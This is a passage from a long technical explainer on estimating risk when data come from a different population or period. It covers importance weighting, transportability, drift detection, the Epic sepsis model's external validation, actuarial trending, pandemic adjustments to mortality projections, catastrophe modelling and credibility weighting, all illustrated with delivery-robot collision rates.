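The weighted estimate is less certain than one from 10,000 trips in the second city, because it relies mainly on the 1,000 night trips. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Here it is 10,000²/(9,000 × 0.44² + 1,000 × 6²), or about 2,650, which is nearly three quarters less than the 10,000 trips in the log.

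For collisions, even 2,650 is too high. The formula assumes that outcomes vary equally in all kinds of case, but night trips have the largest weights and the highest collision rate. The standard error of the weighted rate is about 1.3 per 1,000, the same as from roughly 1,870 trips in the second city. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having only five night collisions.

The loss grows quickly as the two mixes diverge. If only 1% of the recorded trips had been at night, each night trip would need a weight of 60, and 10,000 records would have an effective sample size of about 280. The effective sample size equals the number of records divided by the average squared weight. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that the known guarantees for weighting with limited data require this average to be finite, and that this often fails in practice.

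One remedy is to flatten the weights by raising each to a power λ between 0 and 1, as *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes. With λ = 0.5, the robot's weights become 0.67 and 2.45, and the effective sample size rises to about 7,140. But after the weights are rescaled to average 1, the estimated rate falls to 2.2 per 1,000. This estimate is steadier but too low, and underestimating the risk is the more dangerous error when deciding whether to send robots out at night. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that choosing a single λ ignores the uncertainty about how much correction to apply, and averages models instead.

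Weighting is sometimes unnecessary. Shimodaira showed that if a model can represent the true relation between features and outcome, then with plenty of data it does best when all records are weighted equally. A model with separate rates for day and night would learn 1 and 5 per 1,000 from the unweighted log, and the operator could apply those rates to any mix of the two. Weights help when the model is too simple. A model that ignored the time of day would produce a single rate, and weighting would move it from 1.4 to 3.4 per 1,000.

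### Fog, which has no weight

The derivation divides by p_old(x), so it requires overlap, meaning that every kind of trip that occurs in the second city must also occur in the log. Suppose a tenth of the second city's trips take place in fog, which the first city never has. The weight for foggy trips would be 0.1/0, which is undefined, and the log contains no foggy trip to apply it to.

This failure is easy to overlook because a program that weights the recorded trips and rescales the weights to average 1 will still produce a number. If the mix of day and night is the same among the clear trips, the result will be 3.4 per 1,000, and using it amounts to assuming that fog makes no difference. The records support an estimate for nine tenths of the trips, and the remaining tenth needs either data from elsewhere or a worst-case bound.

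Unless the records overlap with the new conditions, they can't show whether the relation between features and outcome has changed. For example, if they contain no collision rate for fog, there is nothing to compare the new rate with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift becomes ill-defined when some cases occur in only the old or only the new data.

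*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) presents a monitoring program that trains two classifiers to tell old cases from recent ones, one using only the cases' features and the other also using the outcome. If the features alone are enough to tell the cases apart, the mix of cases has changed. If adding the outcome improves the guess, the relation between features and outcome has changed. But when the features already identify nearly every recent case, adding the outcome can't improve the guess much, so the score for a changed relation is close to zero even if the relation has changed. A simpler program might then report that the relation is intact, but this one reports that the two periods are incomparable and that more data should be collected.

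### Which features to adjust for

The operator reweighted by time of day, but the two cities will also differ in the colour of the robots, the width of the pavements and the price of the meals. Adjusting for every difference would leave a very small effective sample, and some adjustments make the estimate worse.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a method for deciding. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment in each age group. They want the average effect in New York, where people are older. The natural calculation is

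P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z),

where z is age, the asterisk marks New York, and do(x) means that someone set the treatment to x, so that patients did not choose it themselves. The formula takes the effect at each age from Los Angeles and the ages from New York. The robot calculation has the same form, with rates from the first city and the mix of day and night from the second.

To work out when the formula is justified, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and add a marker S pointing at every variable whose causes may work differently in the two populations. In the New York example, S points at age. Leaving out an arrow from S to the outcome assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. A set of features is sufficient for the adjustment if, once we know those features and fix the treatment, S gives no further information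 about the outcome. This means the features must block every route by which the differences between the populations could affect the outcome.

The next example replaces age with language proficiency. Nobody has recorded age, and proficiency varies with age but affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. Suppose proficiency is higher in New York. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers acquire language skills younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs some adjustment. Both explanations fit the same data, so no statistical test on the recorded variables can distinguish between them.

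The robots could face the same ambiguity. Suppose the log records whether a robot's headlights were on but not the time of day, and in the first city headlights came on only at night. In the second city they are on for 60% of trips. If this is because more trips take place at night, the reweighted figure of 3.4 per 1,000 is right. If it is because a local rule requires headlights in daylight, and headlights make no difference by day, the rate is still 1.4 per 1,000. An engineer who knew about the rule could tell which figure is right.

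When the action itself changes a feature, the weights have to reflect the values expected under that action. A robot told to take a longer route will meet a different number of road crossings, so the operator has to weight by the crossings expected on that route rather than by the mix over all trips in the city. In Pearl and Bareinboim's formula, the weights P*(z) become P*(z | do(x)).

If S points directly at the outcome, as it would if the second city's cyclists rode on the pavements, reweighting by the recorded features won't fix the estimate. The operator must either record what makes the difference, such as the number of cyclists, or collect new outcomes. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that their method requires a lot of background knowledge, but reply that any transfer of results relies on such assumptions. They add that researchers tend to publish vague lists of threats to validity without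 stating the assumptions they make. This seems right, since an operator who copies a collision rate to a new city without drawing a diagram is still assuming that the cities don't differ in any way that affects the rate.

### Records of someone else's decisions

A risk estimate for an action often relies on records from a time when a different person or system chose the actions. In the first city, for example, a dispatcher decided whether to send robots out in the rain, and an earlier version of the software controlled how they drove.

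Weighting can correct for those choices when the recorded features include everything that influenced them. *Stratified Learning* (2021) cites a result by Zadrozny that each record should count in inverse proportion to its chance of getting into the data. If the dispatcher had sent robots out on every dry night but only on one drizzly night in four, picked at random, each trip in drizzle should count four times. Storms had no chance of getting into the log, so, like fog, they can't be given a weight.

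The same idea applies when the software changes. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) lists learning from another policy's actions as a case of covariate shift. Suppose the old version chose at random, crossing a side street immediately 5% of the time and otherwise waiting for a longer gap, while the new version would cross immediately half the time. The weight for each action is its new probability divided by its old one, which is 10 for crossing immediately and about 0.53 for waiting. With these weights, 10,000 recorded crossings provide about as much information as 1,900 recorded with the new version.

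Weights multiply when a trip involves several decisions. With three such crossings per trip, 10,000 recorded trips would provide only about as much information as 70 trips driven with the new software. Old records are therefore much more reliable for evaluating a small change to the software than for evaluating a new way of driving.

Records of human decisions can also mislead because people act on things that nobody records. Suppose remote operators used to drive the robots and crossed at once only when the road was empty, but the log didn't record traffic. It would show very few collisions after immediate crossings. Software that treated this frequency as the risk of crossing at once would cross in front of cars, and no weighting by the recorded features could reveal the mistake. The frequency of collisions (y) when an operator chose to cross at once (x), P(y | x), differs from the frequency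 when the software makes the robot cross at once, P(y | do(x)).

Randomisation solves this problem. Pearl and Bareinboim show that if the original data came from a randomised experiment, differences between populations in who tends to receive the treatment don't matter. The operator could let the software choose at random between two options that engineers already consider safe, so that nobody's unrecorded reasons affect the choice, but it couldn't responsibly do this with storms.

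Earlier decisions can also determine which outcomes anyone sees. A hospital discovers an infection only if someone orders the test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies this problem together with a covariate shift, using records of more than 200,000 US intensive-care admissions. It trains a model at one hospital and evaluates it at others whose patients differ in age, race and ethnicity. One experiment uses real patients but simulates their outcomes and which of those outcomes get recorded. Without simulation, nobody could check the answers, because the true error depends partly on unobserved outcomes.

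### How well shift detectors warn of bad estimates

Monitoring software usually tracks features, because outcomes become known late or not at all. Recent studies suggest that its alarms are weak evidence about whether a risk estimate has become inaccurate.

Drift detectors can raise an alarm when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five common detectors for 30 simulated days on batches drawn from the same census data as the reference set, so any alarm was false. The population stability index, a comparison of histograms popular in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on about 12 days with batches of 150 and on fewer than 2 with batches of 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged at most 0.4 days of false alarms at any batch size. The log's forty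 rainy night trips would make a batch smaller than any Singh tried, so an alarm from the stability index would not be evidence that conditions had changed.

Singh then raised the ages in the data by 5 to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected up to 90% of the days with a shift. Maximum mean discrepancy, at its default settings, detected almost none, so its low rate of false alarms doesn't show that it is a good detector. Singh also says that stricter thresholds, meant to correct for testing many features at once, greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts are the same with and without them. The study used one dataset and changed one feature, so the ranking of detectors may not hold elsewhere.

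A test can correctly detect that data have shifted without showing whether the risk has changed. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) studied a tumour-classifying model on 20 batches of microscope images from two outside sites. A measure of shift in the images detected changes such as a different scanner or stain, but it did not reliably predict whether the model's accuracy would fall. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) makes the same criticism of shift detectors in general.

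Sometimes the apparent shift is a fault in the data. If a robot's clock fails and the log records day trips as night trips, reweighting will raise the estimated risk even though the trips are no more dangerous than before. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce the observed change on older data with known outcomes, treating changes in the population separately from faults in the pipeline that prepares the features. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, this separation generally improved their estimates of how well a model was performing and how much a repair would help.

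Oda measured how often detectors correctly identify the kind of shift. The main test used simulated streams of 20,000 cases, with any change starting halfway, and ten runs for each type of stream. A detector that used only features gave no false alarms and found every covariate shift, but missed every concept shift. Detectors that monitored a model's errors also raised alarms on covariate shifts, and an operator who mistook those alarms for concept shifts would have retrained the model with almost no benefit. In one comparison, retraining on 2,000 labelled cases changed accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. After one of the concept shifts, retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86%.

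Oda's own monitor made no mistakes in 40 runs, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. It needed between 500 and 1,650 cases to detect a change. When outcomes arrived 1,000 cases late, it detected concept shifts exactly 1,000 cases later, but the delay did not affect its detection of covariate shifts. These figures are probably optimistic for rare accidents, because at the first city's overall rate the robots would have only two or three collisions in 1,650 trips, too few to reveal a concept shift.

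Other researchers monitor the harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful if it raises a model's running risk, its average expected loss since deployment, too far above the level under normal conditions. This measure ignores harmless changes of scanner, but an average over the whole past can react slowly. If the night collision rate doubled from 5 to 10 per 1,000 trips after 10,000 night trips, the running average would be only about 5.5 per 1,000 after another 1,000 trips.

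An average over all cases can also hide a change in a small group. In the first city, doubling the night rate would raise the overall rate only from 1.4 to 1.9 per 1,000. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore tests for changes in the mix and in the outcome, both overall and in detail, to find the subgroups in which a model has got worse.

### Which kind of shift is most common

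No study has counted how often each kind of shift occurs across real applications. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) says that covariate shift is prevalent in image recognition, because people label the same picture the same way everywhere. It says that concept shift is prevalent in tables of data about people, because of missing variables and hidden causes. Its experiments cover 7,650 shifts between places in three such datasets, on income, mobility and public health insurance. Accident logs are also tables, so risk estimates based on them probably face concept shift, which is the harder problem.

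A missing variable can produce a concept shift. Suppose night trips have 4 collisions per 1,000 on lit streets and 14 on unlit ones, and the log doesn't include lighting. If 10% of night trips use unlit streets, the overall night rate is 5 per 1,000. In a city where 40% do, it is 8. The relation between night and collisions has changed, although darkness and street lights affect robots exactly as before. Recording the lighting would turn the concept shift into a covariate shift, which weighting can correct. Which kind of shift dominates therefore depends on which features people record.

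In medicine, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of the US Veterans Health Administration, identifies changes in patients' characteristics and in the frequency of the outcome as the two main causes of worsening performance. This differs from the claim about tables, but neither source gives a count to support its general statement.

Real shifts also often combine a change in the mix with a change in the relation. Oda's monitor detected both in all five documented changes it examined, which came from sensor recordings of insects made as the temperature varied. On Oda's scale, where the two components together can't exceed 0.69, the change in mix scored 0.26 to 0.31 and the change in relation 0.13 to 0.24.

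We have only indirect evidence of how much each kind of shift reduces accuracy. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tested two leading models for tabular data on nine datasets with real shifts, and both were more accurate under covariate shift than under concept shift. But the comparison is between different datasets, some of which may be easier to predict. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites tests in which several leading correction methods failed to improve predictions of death at other hospitals. We would expect this if hospitals differ in ways their records omit.

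### A sepsis model at a new hospital

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, but early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The model triggered alerts in 18% of stays, yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

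Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and ignored scores generated after treatment had begun. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's definition was imprecise but its analysis wasn't wrong. Reweighting Epic's records by patients' features could not have corrected the definition.

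The model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83 across external validations.

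Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital system can adjust using its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. All four systems had adjusted the new version beforehand, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from local data and how much from the new design.

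The scores still didn't mean the same thing everywhere. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The new model may also have influenced the records used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt both orders. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. But all four systems already used alerts from the original model, so their earlier rates were open to the same influence. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

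## Adjusting past years that no longer represent the present

Insurers set next year's premiums from past claims, but prices, buildings and medical care change while the claims accumulate. Actuaries must decide how many years to count and whether to adjust the older ones. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance Industry Catastrophe Management Practices* (2001), they use the latest one to five years, and occasionally up to ten, for most property and casualty insurance other than catastrophe cover. Using fewer years makes premiums respond faster to change but also makes them less steady. The best number of years depends on how much data there is and how much claims vary from year to year.

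### Restating, trending, weighting and leaving out

Suppose the operator of the delivery robots wants to predict next year's repair costs. Over the past four years, collisions cost $90, $100, $117 and $120 per 1,000 trips, an average of about $107. But the repair shop raised its prices by 10% at the start of year 3, so the first two figures are out of date.

Actuaries usually begin by restating old figures in current terms. At today's prices, the first two years would have cost $99 and $110, which raises the average to $111.50. This correction adds little error, because the operator knows how much prices rose. Past figures also need adjusting when definitions change. If the operator had started counting brushes with hedges as collisions in year 3, it would have to recount the earlier years or exclude those brushes from the later ones.

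The restated costs still rise every year. A straight line fitted to them climbs by $7 a year and reaches $129 in year 5. We get the same answer by moving each year's figure forward to year 5 at $7 a year, which gives $127, $131, $131 and $127, and taking the average.

The operator could instead give recent years more weight. Weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% produce an estimate of $115. Leaving out year 1, perhaps because the robots were working in a quieter district then, gives $116.

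These estimates differ because the restated average assumes that costs will fall back to their four-year level in year 5, while the trend assumes that they will keep rising at the same pace. An average weighted toward recent years follows a rise but lags behind it. The operator can't tell from four numbers which assumption is right, and so needs to know why costs rose. If the fleet was gradually moving into busier districts and the move is now complete, the trend will overshoot, and it would be better to reweight the records by district.

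### The error a trend adds

The four trended figures all lie within $2 of their average, which makes $129 look very precise. A naive calculation treats them as four separate measurements of next year's cost. Their squared deviations sum to 16. Fitting a line to four points leaves two degrees of freedom, so the variance is 16/2, or 8. The standard error of the average is then √(8/4), or $1.41.

This calculation ignores the uncertainty in the slope. If costs really rise by $8 a year, the operator should have moved the first year's figure forward by $32 instead of $28, and the other three figures are also too low. Averaging doesn't cancel errors that all point the same way. The standard error of a fitted line at year x is

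s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where s is the square root of the variance, n is the number of years and x̄ is their midpoint. For year 5 this gives √8 × √(1/4 + 2.5²/5), or $3.46, which is 2.4 times the naive figure. The ratio doesn't depend on the costs themselves, so anyone who projects one year ahead from four years of data and ignores the slope's uncertainty will understate the error by the same factor. Three years ahead, the factor is 4.1.

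With so few years of data, a 95% range extends 4.3 standard errors either way, from about $114 to $144. Even this range assumes that costs follow a straight line and will keep doing so. An operator could instead use the industry-wide trend, which would be less noisy, but other companies' robots may work in different conditions.

### The pandemic years in mortality projections

UK pension schemes and life insurers need to forecast death rates decades ahead. Many use a model from the Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI), a company owned by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries. The model estimates current rates of improvement from about forty years of data for England and Wales, then blends them into a long-term rate that each user chooses. The CMI names each edition after its last year of data.

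The CMI reports that age-adjusted mortality was about 10% above the 2015–2019 average in 2020, 4% above it in 2021 and 1% above it in 2022. It was similar to the average in 2023, then 4% lower in 2024 and 6% lower in 2025. A trend fitted to these years depends heavily on where it starts. Mortality fell by about 3.1% a year from 2020 to 2025, but by less than 0.8% a year from the middle of the 2015–2019 period to 2025.

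The standard editions treated the pandemic years as follows.

| Edition | Weight on 2020 and 2021 | Weight on later years |
|---|---|---|
| CMI_2020 | 0% (data end in 2020) | None available |
| CMI_2021 | 0% | None available |
| CMI_2022 | 0% | 25% on 2022 |
| CMI_2023 | 0% | 15% on 2022 and 2023 |
| CMI_2024 | 100%, with a separate pandemic term | 100%, with the same term |
| CMI_2025 | 100%, with a separate pandemic term | 100%, with the same term |

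The CMI gave 2020 and 2021 no weight because it considered them outliers that were a poor guide to future mortality. It was less sure about 2022. Death rates had become less volatile but remained above their 2019 level, and COVID-19 had accounted for only part of the excess in recent months. The CMI concluded that some of the increase might last, but it thought that giving 2022 full weight would cut projected life expectancy by more than most users would find reasonable. It gave the year a 25% weight instead, which was still the main reason life expectancy at 65 fell by about seven months for men and six for women.

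*Working Paper 168* set out the CMI's plan to raise the weight in later editions until it reached 100% in or around 2025. Instead, the weight fell. The CMI (2024) proposed 10% for both 2022 and 2023, and the final edition used 15%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a weight's effect isn't proportional to its size. The CMI notes that a 15% weight on the two years put life expectancy slightly closer to the full-weight result than to the zero-weight one.

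Nobody could have measured the correct weight in 2023, because it depended on how long the excess deaths would last. But choosing a weight partly by whether users would accept the result makes the influence of the new data depend on what users already expect. The CMI (2025) acknowledged that the approach "required subjective judgements" and proposed modelling the pandemic explicitly.

Since CMI_2024, the model has therefore split mortality into an underlying rate and a pandemic "overlay", which starts in 2020 and halves every year. An overlay of 12% in 2020, for example, would shrink to 6% in 2021 and to less than 0.4% by 2025. Mortality in 2024 was 6% below the 2015–2019 average at ages 75–100 but 5% above it at ages 20–44. No single weight for a whole year could represent both groups, so the CMI also let trends differ more by age.

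The newest edition, CMI_2025, keeps this method and adds another year of data. It raises projected life expectancy at 65 by about eight weeks for men and six for women (CMI, 2026). The CMI considered three further changes of method and adopted none, but calls these "subjective decisions" that it may revisit.

An explicit overlay is easier to test than a weight because it predicts a pattern that can be checked against data. The CMI (2025) found that the UK pattern fit data for American men poorly. Excess mortality in the United States was about as high in 2021 as in 2020, so halving the overlay in 2021 left part of the pandemic's effect in the estimate of underlying mortality. Keeping the overlay constant for two years before halving it worked better. An adjustment that suits one country's records can therefore distort another's, even for the same event.

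### Hurricane Andrew and catastrophe models

The pandemic filled recent records with unusual deaths. Florida's insurers had the opposite problem in 1992, when their recent records contained unusually few hurricanes.

Insurers had traditionally estimated hurricane losses by averaging ten or more years of claims. Hurricane Andrew, which struck the coast south of Miami on 24 August 1992, cost them about $15.5 billion. *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998) cites a trade publication's report that many weather experts had expected even the worst US hurricane to cost less than $10 billion. Nine insurers became insolvent as a direct result of the storm.

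Part of the problem was the period insurers averaged over. The industry's records of homeowners' claims began in 1960, and the American Academy of Actuaries notes that intense hurricanes were unusually rare after that. Meanwhile, the value of insured coastal property in Florida rose from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993. Karen Clark, who founded the modelling firm Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in 1987, told Business Insurance that insurers had stopped tracking how much property they covered in each area. Builders had also failed to follow building codes, which made the damage worse, and shortages of materials and labour made repairs more expensive.

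Adjusting past losses only for inflation can understate what the same event would cost now. Clark (1986) gives the example of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management*. The earthquake caused $364 million of losses, equal to $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars, but some researchers estimated that a repeat would cost more than $30 billion. Most of the difference came from construction since 1906.

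Clark proposed simulating storms instead of averaging claims. The model used records of hurricanes from 1900 to 1985 and worked through these steps:

1. Draw the number of hurricanes that reach the US coast in a simulated year.
2. Draw a landfall location for each, using smoothed frequencies so that a stretch of coast with no recorded hurricane can still have one.
3. Draw the storm's central pressure, size, forward speed and direction.
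4. Calculate the wind speed in each postal district and the share of property value it would destroy.
5. Apply those shares to the property that the insurer covers now.

Thousands of simulated years give a distribution of losses, including losses larger than any on record.

In effect, Clark replaced a reference class of past claims with one of past storms. Clark assumed that the frequency and severity of storms follow stable probability distributions, and used current data for property values, locations and construction. This is an improvement because storm records are longer than claims records and don't depend on how many houses people had built. But the stability assumption is doubtful, because Lecomte and Gahagan describe active and quiet periods lasting two or three decades or more. A frequency averaged over 86 years could therefore be wrong for the next ten.

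The models gained credibility when AIR estimated, within hours of Andrew's landfall, that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Churney and Ma (2012), who worked for the firm, recall that most of the industry was sceptical. The result supported the model's damage calculations rather than its estimate of how often such storms occur, because AIR already knew where Andrew had struck and how strong it was.

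Modellers still disagree about how much damage a given storm would do. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) reports that a repeat of Hurricane Andrew on the same track would now cost insurers about $70 billion according to one firm and $100 billion according to two others. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018) warns that software updates can also cause large swings in the estimates, though far smaller ones than relying on past losses does. Historical averages remain in use mainly where catastrophes are frequent or make up a small part of the cost.

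### Comparing actual with expected events

Actuaries check their adjustments by dividing the number of events that happened by the number they expected. If the operator expected 20 collisions and the robots had 25, the actual-to-expected ratio is 1.25. Whether that is a warning depends mostly on how many collisions were expected. When events occur independently at a steady rate, their number has a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected number. With 20 expected collisions, chance alone typically moves the ratio by about 0.22 in either direction, so 1.25 is unremarkable.

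The table shows roughly how many collisions the operator must expect at the old rate to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The last column uses the robots' night rate of 5 collisions per 1,000 trips.

| True change in the rate | Expected collisions needed | Night trips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 10 | 2,000 |
| Rises by 50% | 30 | 6,000 |
| Rises by 20% | 165 | 33,000 |
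| Rises by 10% | 640 | 128,000 |

A period without collisions is evidence of improvement, at the same 5% level, only if the operator would have expected about three collisions in that period, which takes 600 night trips.

Regular checking produces more false alarms. An operator who tests each month's collisions separately at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Shared conditions, such as an icy winter, also affect every robot at once. If the true rate typically varies by 10% from one winter to the next, the operator needs data from more winters to tell whether a 10% rise is permanent, even with millions of trips in a single winter.

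The expected number of deaths also depends on the choice of reference class. In its 2022 edition, the CMI put 2022 mortality 6% above the 2019 level, but in its newest edition it puts 2022 mortality only 1% above the 2015–2019 average. Much of the gap arises because mortality was unusually low in 2019. England and Wales have more than half a million deaths a year, so chance explains almost none of the gap.

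### When a software release changes the risk

Death rates and building stocks usually change over years, but new software can change a robot's collision risk overnight. The age of a record then matters less than the version that produced it. Just after a release, yesterday's trips are as out of date as last year's if both used the old version, so giving more weight to recent trips doesn't help. Fitting a trend across releases doesn't help either, because one good update doesn't mean the next will bring the same improvement.

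Waiting for new records may take too long. If the fleet makes 1,000 night trips between releases, the operator expects five collisions per version at the old rate. An alarm set at ten collisions would miss a doubling of the risk 46% of the time, and by then the next version would be out. The operator could instead run the old and new versions on the same nights, each on half the fleet, so that both face the same weather. But both rates are then uncertain, so reliably detecting a doubling takes about 20 expected collisions in the half with the old software, twice as many as in the table.

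Clark's method, which applies old storms to today's houses, suggests a way to keep using the old records. The operator can assume that street hazards, such as cyclists swerving or cars pulling out, are as frequent as before, and simulate how the new software responds to them. This works only if the simulator accurately reproduces braking, sensors and other people's reactions, and if the new software doesn't drive the robots into situations that the old version avoided.

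The operator can also use past releases as a reference class. Suppose that 2 of the last 40 releases raised the night collision rate tenfold until engineers withdrew them, while the rest left it at 5 per 1,000. Before any trips with the next release, its estimated rate is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 50, or 7.25 per 1,000. This figure is rough because 2 bad releases in 40 are compatible with anywhere from under 1% to about 17% of releases being bad. But if the operator deletes the two bad releases from the records because engineers have fixed those bugs, the estimate drops to 5 per 1,000, which assumes that the next release will contain no serious new bugs.

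## Blending thin data with data from a broader class

Most rules for choosing between reference classes pick one class and set the others aside. Actuaries often keep both a narrow class and a broader one, and take a weighted average:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × complement.

The risk's own rate comes from data on that risk, which actuaries call the subject experience. The complement of credibility, or complement, is an estimate from other data, often a broader class. For the delivery robot on a rainy night, the own rate is zero collisions in 40 trips, and the complement could be the general night rate of 5 per 1,000. The credibility weight Z is the weight given to the own rate, and it ranges from 0, which would mean ignoring the 40 trips, to 1, which would mean trusting them completely.

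Venter's *Credibility* describes how the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used the batting averages of 18 baseball players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Giving some weight to the other players' averages when predicting each player's made the predictions considerably more accurate overall.

### The classical standard

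The older way of setting Z goes back to a 1914 paper by Albert Mowbray. The actuary first works out how many claims a class needs before its rate can be used on its own. A common standard is enough claims that the observed number has a 90% chance of falling within 5% of the expected number.

If claims occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With μ expected claims, the standard deviation is √μ. A normal distribution, which is a good approximation for large counts, has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The requirement is therefore

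0.05μ ≥ 1.645√μ, or μ ≥ (1.645/0.05)² ≈ 1,082.

A class with at least 1,082 claims gets full credibility, or Z = 1. Venter calls this a widely used standard, but it depends on two arbitrary choices. Raising the probability from 90% to 95% would increase the threshold to 1,537 claims, and allowing an error of 10% instead of 5% would reduce it to 271.

A class with fewer claims gets partial credibility. With n claims, its weight is Z = √(n/1,082), so 271 claims get a weight of about one half. The square root keeps random error at the level the standard allows. A count of about n has a typical random error of 1/√n of the count, and multiplying by Z reduces this to 1/√1,082, or about 3%, for every n. Dean's *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives a similar proof for the average size of a claim and notes that the proof treats the complement as having little or no random error.

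The classical standard requires a lot of data when accidents are rare. At 5 collisions per 1,000 trips, the robots would need about 216,000 night trips to reach full credibility. The 10,000 night trips on file, with 50 collisions, would get a weight of only 0.21. Estimating the cost of accidents takes even more data, because a few large losses can dominate the total. In Venter's example of commercial fires, where the standard deviation of a loss is seven times the average, full credibility takes about 54,000 claims.

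The rainy night trips get no weight, since they include no collisions and √(0/1,082) is zero. A class with 100,000 trips and no collisions would also get no weight, although that record would be strong evidence of safety. The operator can avoid this by using the expected number of collisions instead of the observed number. At the general night rate, 500 collisions would be expected in 100,000 trips, which gives a weight of 0.68. But Dean says that actuaries usually use the observed number because they don't know the expected one.

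The classical weight also doesn't depend on how good the complement is. Feldblum's discussion of *The Complement of Credibility* gives the example of a class with 164 claims. With a full-credibility standard of 1,024 claims, the class's own data get 40% of the weight, whether the other 60% goes to last year's rate, another territory or another class.

This makes more sense if the aim is to keep premiums steady. Feldblum imagines a regulator who has no data on a new type of insurance and sets the premium, before expenses and profit, at a randomly drawn $670. Five years later, sparse claims data suggest a premium of $245. With a Z of 40%, the classical method gives 0.4 × $245 + 0.6 × $670 = $500. The $670 contains no information, so the best estimate is $245, but customers and regulators are used to the old premium. A robot's planner has no such reason to stay close to an old figure, and accuracy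 matters more than stability when deciding whether a trip is safe.

### Bühlmann's weight

The other main method chooses Z to make the estimate as accurate as possible. Albert Whitney published a formula of this kind in 1918, but it is now named after the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann, who developed it in the 1960s.

Suppose an estimator has records for many classes. Let θ be the true rate in one of them and μ the average of the true rates across all of them, which serves as the complement. Let v be the variance of a single observation within a class, averaged over the classes, and let a be the variance of the true rates between classes. The error of the blended estimate is

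Z(own rate − θ) + (1 − Z)(μ − θ).

The first part is chance error in the class's own data, which has variance v/n after n observations. The second part comes from treating the class as average, and its variance is a. Chance error averages zero whatever the true rate is, so the two parts are uncorrelated and the expected squared error is

Z²v/n + (1 − Z)²a.

This is smallest when its derivative with respect to Z is zero, which happens when Zv/n = (1 − Z)a. Solving for Z gives

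Z = n/(n + k), where k = v/a.

The constant k is the number of observations at which a class's own data and the complement get equal weight. It is large when individual observations are noisy or when classes are similar, because in both cases the broad average is a relatively good guide.

If k is 460 for the robots, the 40 rainy night trips get a weight of 40/(40 + 460) = 0.08. The blended estimate is 0.08 × 0 + 0.92 × 5, or 4.6 collisions per 1,000 trips. The 40 trips without a collision lower the estimate slightly, as they should, but not to zero.

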